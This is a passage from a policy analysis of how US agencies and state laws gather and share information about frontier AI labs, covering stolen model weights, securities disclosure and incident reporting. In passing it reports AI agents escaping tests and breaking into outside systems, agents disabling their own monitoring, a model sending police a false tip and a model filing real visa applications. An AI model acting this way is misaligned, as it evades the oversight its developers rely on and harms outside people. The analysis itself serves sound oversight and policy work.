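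The result depends heavily on the 1 percent figure, which nobody knows how to measure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan. His estimate wasn't limited to Anthropic's models, but if the chance in the third row were 10 percent, the expected loss would be a tenth of the company's value, which would be hard to call immaterial.

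Lawyers would also object that size alone doesn't determine whether something is important. In 1999 the SEC's staff told companies not to assume that an error in their accounts is unimportant because it is under 5 percent. A small error can matter if it turns a loss into a profit or hides a crime. Similarly, in 2011 the Supreme Court let a shareholders' suit go ahead against Matrixx, whose cold remedy some users blamed for the loss of their sense of smell. The reports were too few to be statistically significant, but the remedy's brand brought in about 70 percent of the company's sales.

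This objection is especially strong for Anthropic, which has built its reputation on safety. A break-in that cost almost nothing could be material if it suggested that the company had exaggerated its precautions, or if it made Congress more likely to restrict its models. But a fact still has to affect the shares to be material, and some facts that would most worry a security official may not affect them.

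### Four business days to report a hack

Since December 2023, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K has required most listed companies to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. The report describes what happened, when, how far it spread and how it is likely to affect the company. It can leave out technical details that would hinder the company's response to the incident.

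The attorney general can delay the report if publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and a second can add another 30. In extraordinary national security cases, a third can add 60 more. After that, the company needs the SEC's permission to delay further.

A company that wants to delay disclosing an incident normally asks the FBI, which passes the request to the Justice Department. The government therefore learns of the incident before the public does. AT&T received two delays in 2024, after hackers copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. It learned of the theft in April and announced it in July.

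### If somebody steals model weights

The theft of a frontier developer's model weights would clearly be a cybersecurity incident. Suppose staff at a listed lab discover on Monday, March 1, 2027 that an intruder has copied the weights of its best model. After investigating what the intruder took, its managers decide on Friday, March 12 that the theft is material. The report would be due on Thursday, March 18, or on July 16 with all three delays.

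Delaying a public report could be useful. Foreign intelligence services would learn from the report that a copy of the weights exists outside the lab, and some would try to buy or steal it. Investigators might also want to watch the intruder for longer.

But the lab might decide that the theft isn't material. Shareholders would certainly care if a rival company released the stolen model cheaply, because the lab would lose customers. If a foreign government instead used it in secret to find security flaws in other countries' networks, the lab might not lose any sales.

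In a similar case, the network equipment company F5 learned in August 2025 that hackers working for a foreign state had copied some of its products' source code. The Justice Department approved a delay, and F5 announced the theft in October, although it said at the time that the incident had not materially affected its operations. A lab that reached the same conclusion about stolen weights could argue that Item 1.05 didn't require a report.

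### If a company's own agent breaks into another system

Item 1.05 is less useful when a developer's agent is the intruder. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorized event on or through a company's own systems that endangers those systems or the information on them. An agent that escapes from a test and copies a hospital's records acts through the developer's systems, but it endangers the hospital's systems rather than the developer's. On a plain reading, the developer would not have to report the attack under Item 1.05, even if it made international news.

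The hospital's owner might have to file instead, if it is a listed company and the break-in is material to it. But the owner might not know whose agent was responsible, and its report would then describe an unknown attacker even though the developer had logs of exactly what the agent did.

The answer could change if the agent also damaged the developer's own security. OpenAI has said that some of its agents disabled their own monitoring, ABC News reported. At a listed company, that would endanger its own systems and so would probably count as an incident, but the company would still have to find it material before it had to disclose it. Some other misbehavior falls outside the rule completely because it involves no hacking. In July 2026, for example, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation, according to Philadelphia police.

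A listed developer may still have to disclose such events elsewhere, for example in a quarterly report if the events make the company's earlier warnings out of date. It can also file an 8-K voluntarily. Anthropic described the break-ins by its four models in its prospectus, as part of a wider warning to investors, rather than in a report with its own deadline.

### Whether the fear of lawsuits makes companies candid

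The law is strictest about the registration statement. If it contains a material falsehood, or omits a material fact that the company had to include, people who bought the newly issued shares can sue without proving intent to deceive. They can recover up to the offering price. CBS News reported that Anthropic's offering raised $81.3 billion, and in theory the company could owe most of that. Companies that are already public get some legal protection for honest forecasts if they add meaningful warnings, but Congress excluded initial public offerings.

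This gives a company a strong reason to warn about everything, since nobody sues a company for warning too much. The risk factors in Anthropic's filing run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills. Anthropic's would take more than four and a half hours to read at an ordinary pace, which is close to the avalanche of information that the Supreme Court hoped to prevent.

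Liability has also forced companies to admit some problems. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for describing misuse of its users' data as only a possibility when it knew the misuse had already happened. The following year the SEC fined the technology company Unisys $4 million for describing cyberattacks as hypothetical after hackers had broken in. Careful lawyers now make sure that a warning mentions anything similar that has already happened. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The wording is standard, but it discloses that people have already got around the safeguards, which the company could have left out of a blog post.

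Mills called the filing "an unusually candid warning", while Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down the danger a good deal to sound like a normal company. Both views have some support, because Anthropic admitted to more kinds of danger than any company before it, but often in general language. Its lawyers would also want general language, since any specific claim about a safeguard could turn out to be false.

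The threat of lawsuits may be getting weaker. Since September 2025 the SEC has been willing to let companies go public with rules that send shareholders' complaints to arbitration instead of court. Arbitration usually takes place in private and makes it harder for shareholders to bring claims as a group. If these rules became common, companies would have less to fear from vague or incomplete warnings, and fewer internal documents would become public through lawsuits.

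Officials can learn more from these filings by checking what has changed. The economists Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen found that American companies mostly repeat the previous year's wording in their reports. When a company did make large changes, especially to its risk factors, bad news often followed, and investors were slow to notice. An official who compared Anthropic's filings of October 26 and November 2 would have found the new warning about accelerated research almost immediately. It did not appear in the 90 pages of risks in the October filing.

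## Who in government may read what is collected

Any official can read Anthropic's prospectus, but the FTC, CFIUS and the SEC keep much of what companies send them confidential, even from other parts of the government. An FTC lawyer could know that a lab protects its model weights poorly while nobody at the National Security Agency (NSA) does. Whether such information reaches the right officials depends on which law the agency used to collect it and whether anyone at the agency recognizes it as a warning.

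### The FTC can share with law enforcement

The FTC can't publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information, but Section 6(f) of the FTC Act lets it share them with a law enforcement agency. The agency must first certify that it will keep the information confidential and use it only for official law enforcement purposes.

The rules for civil investigative demands (CIDs) are stricter. The confidentiality section of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* allows only authorized FTC staff to examine what a company hands over, unless the company consents. A federal law enforcement agency can get copies if it asks in writing, gives the same certification, and needs them for its own investigation or proceeding. It must then handle them under the same restrictions as the FTC.

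The certificate must describe the law enforcement activity and explain why the material is relevant, according to the eCFR. The FTC sends the company a copy of the certificate unless the requesting agency asks it not to, so the FBI could read a lab's files without the lab knowing.

A company's answers to a 6(b) order are slightly less protected. If the company marks them confidential, the FTC can release them outside law enforcement only after deciding that they contain no trade secrets or confidential commercial information. It must give the company ten days' notice, and the company can ask a federal court to block the release.

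One exception lets the FTC give other federal agencies company-level data for economic, statistical or policymaking purposes, which could suit security officials who only want to understand the industry. But it covers only data collected under a provision on independent agencies' questionnaires. Congress created the exception in 1980 and replaced that provision later the same year, so it's unclear whether the exception still covers anything.

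Congress can get nearly everything the FTC collects. The FTC can't use the confidentiality rules to refuse a congressional committee's request, although it must tell the company about the request. Those rules also don't limit what the committee does with the material afterwards.

### CFIUS shares with security agencies from the start

CFIUS shares less of what it collects with the public than the FTC does, but much more within the government. Its member security departments and the Departments of State and Justice can all work on the same case. According to CFIUS, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy is also a member, and the National Security Council is an observer.

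The Director of National Intelligence receives every notice. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the director normally has 30 days after CFIUS accepts a notice to analyze the threat, and must ask all the intelligence agencies concerned for their views. The director can give CFIUS a shorter summary if intelligence staff have analyzed the same investor within the past year. When CFIUS finishes with a deal, the analysis goes to the intelligence committees in Congress.

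The Treasury secretary, who chairs CFIUS, can also send information to any other American government body. The information must be important to the committee's national security work, and the secretary can share only as much as national security requires. Allied governments can receive it on the same terms.

### The SEC can share widely but has less to share

Under the eCFR's *Access to nonpublic information*, the SEC may give such information to any federal agency that shows a need for it and promises to keep it confidential, even if the agency isn't investigating a crime. The rule probably covers the confidential draft that OpenAI filed in June, so the NSA could ask to see it.

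The SEC can also share information quickly. The SEC's *Enforcement Manual* (2026) lets supervisors approve conversations with another agency about nonpublic information before that agency has made a formal request, though staff can't hand over documents at that stage. With that approval, an SEC lawyer who found evidence of stolen model weights could call another agency the same day.

The manual is much more protective of whistleblowers. Supervisors can't approve revealing a whistleblower's identity to an agency that isn't listed in the statute. This matters for AI labs, where only a few people may know about a particular weakness, so a detailed tip could reveal who sent it.

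### An email about model weights reaches the FTC

Suppose an AI lab responds to a CID about an agent that escaped from a test. The lab hands over thousands of documents, including an email in which a security engineer complains that 400 employees can copy the weights of its best model and that no alarm would sound if one of them did.

1. **An FTC investigator finds the email.** The investigator can show it to authorized colleagues, including the FTC's own technologists. The FTC can also hire an outside consultant to read it, if the consultant agrees in writing not to disclose it.

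2. **The investigator wants to tell CAISI.** The Commerce Department's AI testing center would be interested, since NIST (2026), its parent agency, lists protecting American AI from adversaries among its focus areas. But CAISI tests models and helps write voluntary standards. It doesn't investigate crimes, so it can't truthfully sign the certificate. The FTC's general counsel handles requests from agencies outside law enforcement, but has no power to waive the statute.

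3. **The investigator thinks of the FBI.** The FBI investigates economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets, so it can sign. But poor security isn't a crime in itself, and the FBI needs an investigation that the email would help. If its agents are already pursuing hackers who target AI labs, they have one. They must still ask for the email in writing, and they may not know it exists. FTC staff could probably suggest that the FBI make a request, without revealing what the email contains.

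4. **The FBI wants to tell the NSA.** The NSA isn't a law enforcement agency, so it couldn't get the email from the FTC, and the FBI has promised to use it only for law enforcement. However, a 2001 law lets officials pass foreign intelligence from a criminal investigation to intelligence agencies despite other restrictions. Its definition includes information about the country's ability to protect itself against foreign spies, so the email might qualify.

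If there is no criminal investigation, the email probably stays with the FTC. The Commerce Department's export enforcement agents could obtain it for a case of their own, but they couldn't give it to CAISI for its work, even though CAISI is also part of Commerce.

The simplest way around these restrictions is for the lab to consent, since it can show its own email to anyone. A company under investigation may want to look cooperative. The FTC could also hire a CAISI expert as a consultant, who would understand the email immediately but couldn't tell anyone at CAISI about it.

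If the lab had disclosed the weakness in a 6(b) report instead, the FTC could publish a finding that hundreds of employees at one unnamed developer can copy its best model. CAISI would then know to ask every developer about the weakness, even without knowing which one had reported it.

### The same weakness in a CFIUS filing

Suppose a foreign government's fund wants regular technical briefings from the lab, and they file a notice that CFIUS accepts on March 1, 2027. CFIUS staff ask who can copy the model weights, and the lab answers that 400 people can.

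Officials from Defense, Energy and Commerce can read the answer as part of the review, without a certificate or a criminal investigation. The intelligence director's analysis of the threat from the deal is due by March 31. Judging how much damage the fund could do would be hard without considering how the lab protects its weights, so the NSA could learn of the problem within a month.

Commerce, unlike CAISI, is a member of CFIUS, and its officials might ask CAISI for technical help with the case. If they wanted CAISI to use the answer for its own work, they would be safest getting the Treasury secretary's authorization.

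Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, may also connect CFIUS to CAISI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited him in the spring to help manage CAISI, according to a report by The Information described in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Kratsios could learn about the lab through CFIUS before CAISI's testers did, but he would need authorization to tell them.

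| Where the information is | FBI | CAISI | NSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, from a CID | Yes, for an investigation, with a written request and certificate | Only if the company consents | Only if the company consents, or perhaps through the FBI |
| FTC, from a 6(b) order | Yes, with a certificate | Only if the company consents or the information isn't commercially sensitive | Same as CAISI, or perhaps through the FBI |
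| CFIUS | Yes, through the Justice Department | Yes, if the Treasury secretary authorizes it | Yes, through the intelligence director |
| SEC | Yes, if it shows a need | Yes, if it shows a need | Yes, if it shows a need |

The FTC has the strictest sharing rules of the three, but its current investigation is the most likely to turn up an email like this. The FTC could not simply send the email to CAISI, whereas CFIUS could lawfully share the same fact with an allied government.

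### Who would recognize the problem

Some warnings are easy to understand. Any security engineer would see the danger in letting 400 people copy a secret file. The FTC has had an Office of Technology since 2023 and has brought data security cases for more than 20 years, so its staff should recognize a weakness like this if it reaches the right person. A lawyer searching the documents for false advertising might not pass it on.

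A test result is harder to judge. If a lab reports that its model answered 60 percent of a set of virology questions, a reader needs to know how hard the questions were, how experts scored, and whether the lab had switched off the model's safeguards. Few people at the FTC or the SEC are likely to have the background to assess these things. When the SEC created its Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit in February 2025, it described the staff as about 30 fraud specialists and lawyers.

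CFIUS can call on better-qualified people, because the Energy Department runs laboratories that study nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens, and the Defense Department includes the NSA. But those experts have other jobs, so they will see a case only if someone decides it is worth their time.

CAISI is the natural place to send a puzzling test result. It is now officially called CAISSI, because Trump told agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The center's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and work with the intelligence agencies on how to run them.

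But it is small. There seems to be no reliable public count of the AI specialists at CAISI, the FTC, the SEC or CFIUS. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's operating budget at only $15 million and considers this too little for its duties. A rough calculation gives an upper limit on its staff:

- **If each specialist costs $250,000 a year:** $15 million ÷ $250,000 = 60 people, with nothing left for computers
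- **Time Anthropic needs to take in $15 million:** about two hours, at its third-quarter revenue

In July Representative Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much the center would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment, FedScoop reports.

CAISI could also lose three of its senior officials, whom the administration planned to move to the White House, Reuters reported in October, again relying on The Information. Other agencies may have more need of what is collected. Trump's June 2 order on AI gives tasks to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Budd (2026). The last two don't enforce criminal law, so they would have the same trouble as CAISI in getting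 documents from the FTC.

### The case for keeping files closed

CFIUS argues that confidentiality brings it more information, since companies might not file voluntarily if they thought news of a deal would get out. The FTC can compel answers, but it depends on companies to explain which records matter. If a lab expected every answer to reach the NSA, its lawyers would probably contest each question, and could argue that the FTC was using a consumer protection law to collect intelligence.

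Wider sharing also creates more copies for spies to steal. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and used unpublished company results to trade shares. In late 2024 Chinese hackers broke into Treasury computers, reportedly including some in the office that handles CFIUS reviews. A government-wide collection of documents about weak security at AI labs would be an obvious target.

Letting intelligence agencies freely read the FTC's files could also endanger the public, because the agencies might obtain Americans' private conversations without a warrant. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their politics, and the FTC's chatbot study asked about users' messages that broke company rules.

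Officials might also use the files against a company they dislike. In 1976, after Richard Nixon's White House had tried to use tax records against his opponents, Congress tightened the limits on who in government could read tax returns. AI companies have similar reasons to worry. Anthropic is in a legal fight with the Pentagon, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also helps lead the White House's AI task force. The FTC's confidentiality rules make no exception for the task force. If White House officials run CAISI, a company that gives documents to CAISI's testers could also be giving them to the president's staff.

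### The case for wider sharing

The attacks of September 11, 2001 showed what can happen when one agency keeps a warning from another. The CIA knew in January 2000 that a future hijacker had a US visa, but the FBI didn't start looking for him until late August 2001. This was partly because the law limited sharing and partly because officials thought the limits were stricter than they were. An FTC lawyer who is unsure of the rules could make the same mistake and decide it's safest to tell nobody.

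Sharing between agencies can also spare companies work. If CAISI can't see what a lab has told the FTC, it has to ask the lab for the same information, and the lab can refuse. If Feldman and colleagues are right that the labs' security is a national responsibility, it makes little sense for a federal agency to know about a serious weakness without telling the agencies that could help fix it.

The arguments for confidentiality are strongest for whole files and users' conversations. They are weaker for a single fact such as the 400 employees, which contains no information about any customer and would help a security official immediately. Congress could let the FTC pass on evidence of stolen or poorly protected model weights to a few named agencies. It could also require the FTC to remove personal data, keep a record of who reads the evidence, and tell the company unless that would endanger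 an investigation.

Such a law would still make companies more careful about what they write down. Congress could reduce that effect by barring agencies from using the shared evidence to punish the company or deny it contracts. The lab would then have less to fear from its engineer's email, and the NSA could offer help before anyone copied the weights.

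## How reporting duties written for AI compare

A president and three state legislatures have created reporting duties specifically for AI developers, and in October 2026 the White House announced another. These duties cover some subjects that the FTC, CFIUS and the SEC miss, but they also have large gaps. The newest may not be legally binding.

### Biden's reporting rule

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to secure supplies for the Korean War. One section lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can meet the country's defense needs. The Commerce Department had long used it to survey defense suppliers. (CFIUS gets its powers from another section of the same Act.)

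The order's text is in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, part of a database of AI laws. The reporting duty applied to companies that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The companies had to keep the government informed about:

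- current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, including whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and power.

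The order covered four of the seven things a security official would want to know: capability tests, protection of weights, computing capacity and models that only staff use. It reached models used only by staff because the reporting duty began with training rather than release. The order had no specific item on security incidents, foreign investors or the vetting of employees. Like the FTC's chatbot orders, it also covered only tests that a company had chosen to run.

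Commerce tested the reporting duty in a pilot survey in early 2024, and that September it proposed making the reports quarterly. A company would have told Commerce whether it had passed the threshold or expected to within six months. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer Commerce's questions and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. Commerce expected no more than 15 companies to qualify. The government would have received at least two reports in the time IAPS thinks China's developers need to catch up.

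Willful refusal to answer is a crime under the Act, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The fine is trivial for an AI company, but executives would probably take the risk of prison seriously.

Critics objected that Biden was using an emergency law to regulate an industry in peacetime. In March 2024 a House subcommittee held a hearing called "White House Overreach on AI" about the order. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. A later order, included in CounselStack's copy of the U.S. Code, told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Commerce never finished its rule, so no court decided whether the Act allowed it. The pilot survey's answers have not become public. A later president could try again if Congress keeps renewing the survey power, which is temporary.

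### What California, New York and Illinois require

State laws now cover some of the same matters. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the main threshold in Biden's order. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (LaRoche, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country.

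| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
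| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) is the source for the New York deadline, and Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) is the source for the Illinois deadline and recipients. California and Illinois shorten their deadlines to 24 hours if an incident puts lives in immediate danger. New York's office can add its own reporting duties, and large developers must file a disclosure statement with it every two years, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

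SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how they protect unreleased model weights, although they can redact details for security reasons. For each new model, they must publish a summary of their tests for catastrophic risks, but they can wait until the day of release, so the government is not guaranteed advance warning.

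A less conspicuous duty may be more useful. A large developer must send California a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Illinois has a similar requirement. Securities law and the FTC's two studies covered internally used models only incidentally, if at all.

### Stolen weights that nobody has to report

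The California law is weaker on incidents. It defines a "critical safety incident" as one of four events:

- Somebody accesses, changes or copies model weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. For example, a model's help with a biological weapon kills more than 50 people, or a cyberattack that it carries out unsupervised does more than $1 billion of damage.
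- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

If a foreign spy copied a lab's best model and used it secretly, the lab would not have to report the theft to California unless somebody got hurt. New York and Illinois modeled much of their laws on California's, so they probably have the same gap. A lab also would not have to report an AI agent that broke into a hospital and copied patients' records, unless the agent had also deceived its developer or done enormous damage.

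The agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a real example of the problem. OpenAI reported the attack to the European Union's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, which also cites assessments that American state laws may be poorly equipped for such events.

When a company must report an event, California requires only a short description, the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. LaRoche points out that the state laws don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the company must keep. The agent's logs might no longer exist when an official reads the report a month later.

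The Illinois audits could reveal more, but *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework. A lab that promised little could pass easily. Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois approach to securities law because the state requires disclosure and leaves others to judge what is disclosed.

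California can choose to send incident reports and employees' warnings to the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The list of documents it may send does not include the summaries about internal use, which the state must restrict to staff who need to see them. The state's emergency office could therefore receive a warning about an unreleased model without the NSA ever seeing the warning.

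### Whether the White House can order companies to report

On October 8, 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form but found the real one when the practice form failed to load, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of the applications.

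The leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, who include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, responded the next day. They wrote that all companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, and called this "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes their full statement.

The statement cites no law that makes compliance compulsory. It doesn't define an incident, and Curi and colleagues note that it sets no penalty for failing to report one. It mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading labs, apparently the accord that the White House announced on September 29. Trump has called that accord "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On the day of the announcement, the vice president praised working with AI companies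 instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

A president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to impose duties on private companies. The Supreme Court made this clear in 1952 when it stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. The Defense Production Act might have supplied the authority for a reporting duty, but the Force did not cite it, so the mandate probably does not bind companies by itself. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on October 15. Its 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI end on February 12, 2027.

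Companies still have good reason to comply. The Force's leaders include senior officials from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which can be valuable customers. Ferguson's FTC also sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic five days after the statement. The FTC might be able to enforce the accord indirectly, too. It has brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary data-transfer programs. If a developer advertised that it had signed the accord and then hid an incident, the FTC could call the claim deceptive, although it would have to show that the accord mattered to customers.

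The Force may have moved away from compulsory reporting. In November it urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage voluntary incident reports, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's site. If this is right, a company could get some protection from federal regulators, but the Force cannot stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing.

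Even under an enforceable duty to report immediately, a developer could report a problem only after noticing it. According to Hoefer, Anthropic's model sent Philadelphia police a false tip in July, and Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A rule on logging and monitoring might have saved more time than a shorter reporting deadline.

### How voluntary guidance could become binding

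The most useful definition of an AI incident comes from voluntary guidance that NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published on October 16. Hoefer explains that the definition covers significant actions that an agent takes without instructions and that compromise its operator's controls, even if they affect nobody outside the company. It also covers near-misses. The agencies recommend keeping tamper-resistant logs and investigating the cause of an incident. If an agent copied its own weights to another server inside the lab, that would count as an incident, although the FTC would probably have no case and California would probably not require a report.

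SB 53 might give federal guidance legal force. California can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own incident rules if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose the federal standard and failed to follow it would violate state law. New York's office can also approve federal alternatives, according to Davis Polk. The choice is voluntary, though, and few developers would accept a stricter rule unless it also saved them work.

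### The six questions answered

| Power or duty | Whom does it reach? | What triggers it? | What may officials ask? | How quickly do answers come? | Who may read them? | What happens on refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6(b) order | Most businesses, private or listed | An FTC vote | Almost anything about the business | 45 days in recent orders, often longer | The FTC, and law enforcement on request | $698 a day, then a court order |
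| CID | Anyone with relevant information | A possible violation | Documents, answers and testimony about it | Weeks or months | The FTC, and law enforcement for its own cases | A court order |
| CFIUS review | Companies with certain foreign investors | A covered transaction | Anything relevant to the deal's risks | Days for follow-up questions | Security departments and intelligence agencies | A subpoena or the loss of the deal |
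| Securities disclosure | Mainly listed companies | A share offering, a reporting date or certain events | Mostly facts that matter to investors | Four business days for a material hack, otherwise usually quarterly | Everyone, once public | SEC penalties and lawsuits |
| Biden's rule (ended in 2025) | Developers above the computing threshold | Planned or current training | Training, weights and test results | Every quarter, as proposed | Commerce, and others in government if it shared them | A fine or prison |
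| State laws | Developers above the same threshold | A release, an incident or a regular date | Mostly fixed subjects | 72 hours or 15 days for incidents | State officials, who can share some reports | State fines |
| Super Intelligence Force mandate | All AI companies | Any incident involving their models | What happened and how the company will fix it | Immediately, in principle | The Force and those affected | No stated penalty |

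Biden's rule would have been the best of these for regular technical information, but it is the only one no longer in effect. CFIUS can ask equally good questions and already has experts to read the answers, but it can act only when a foreign investor is involved. The state laws provide information more regularly than the 6(b) orders but are less flexible, since an official who reads a puzzling risk summary may have no power to demand the tests behind it.

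### The case for adapting existing powers

Agencies can change how they use an existing power much faster than Congress can pass a law. On December 3, 2026, the Justice Department published guidance on how federal prosecutors should judge AI companies' compliance programs. Officials highlighted controls on AI agents, monitoring of their effects and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). The guidance does not require companies to send reports, but it gives them more reason to keep records that investigators could later use. Feldman and colleagues likewise address their proposals to the president rather than Congress.

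The FTC could order the frontier developers to answer the same 6(b) questions every three months. There are few enough developers for the FTC to avoid the clearance process, and its cigarette reports are a precedent. The FTC could connect escaped agents to customers or competition more easily than it could connect foreign spies to them. OpenAI and Anthropic could also object that the FTC's rules require civil investigative demands for investigating deception, and that a "study" of the incidents already under investigation would be a way around those rules.

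When the FTC sends the order, it could also ask each company to let CAISI and the NSA read its answers, but it could not require companies to agree.

CFIUS could require incident reporting in more of its mitigation agreements, as it did with T-Mobile. But the requirement could cover only incidents connected with the foreign investment, which would probably exclude most incidents involving escaped agents. If CFIUS has already cleared the Gulf funds' existing stakes without conditions, it generally can't add reporting duties to those deals now.

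The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended in December 2025 that the agency issue guidance on how companies disclose AI's effects on their business. The SEC could use such guidance to remind listed developers that a stolen model or an escaped agent may be material, but not to make them report incidents that aren't material. The SEC would also have to change its hacking rule to cover a developer's agent that attacks somebody else's computers. That could be slow, since SEC staff first published cybersecurity guidance in 2011 and the four-day reporting rule did not take effect until 2023.

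The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, proposed that NIST tell companies which security incidents they must always report. The October guidance shows that NIST could write a good list, but NIST has no general power to make private companies follow one. In its other proposal, a whistleblower program for warnings about loss of control, the institute recognized this kind of limit and asked the White House to work with Congress.

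### The case for a new law

All these adaptations have the same weakness because the agency has to present a security question as a question about something else. The FTC has to ask about consumers and the SEC about investors, so companies can leave a theft that harms only national security out of their answers to both. An agency that stretches its authority to ask about security directly risks a lawsuit. Companies' chances in such a case have improved since June 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws.

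Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill in 2025 that would require developers above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold to join an Energy Department testing program and supply information on request. Violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day, more than 1,400 times the FTC's. The department's laboratories also have experts who could understand the test results. But the bill would stop companies from releasing models without complying, which makes it much more controversial than a reporting law. The bill has not been enacted.

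Congress could also reduce the fear of lawsuits that makes companies' incident reports less candid. No agency can do this alone. Congress tried it in a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Under that law, regulators generally can't bring a case using information they got only from a company's report, but they can use evidence they find elsewhere. According to Hoefer, similar protection for AI companies would encourage the early reports of incidents and near-misses that GovAI, a research organization, recommends. The protection could also make it harder for people harmed by an AI agent to learn what happened.

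A new law could easily turn out weaker than its supporters hope. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but NYU Stern's center reports that it was dropped in negotiations that the industry strongly influenced. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging around published safety frameworks, so Congress might copy the state laws, including the gap that lets a lab avoid reporting stolen weights. It might also override those laws, leaving the government with less information than before.

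It would probably be best to use both an FTC order and a new law, starting with the order. The FTC could send frontier developers a quarterly 6(b) order within weeks, and the replies would show which questions produce useful answers. Congress could then write those questions into a law that covers theft and escapes even when no one is hurt, and that lets CAISI and the NSA read the replies.
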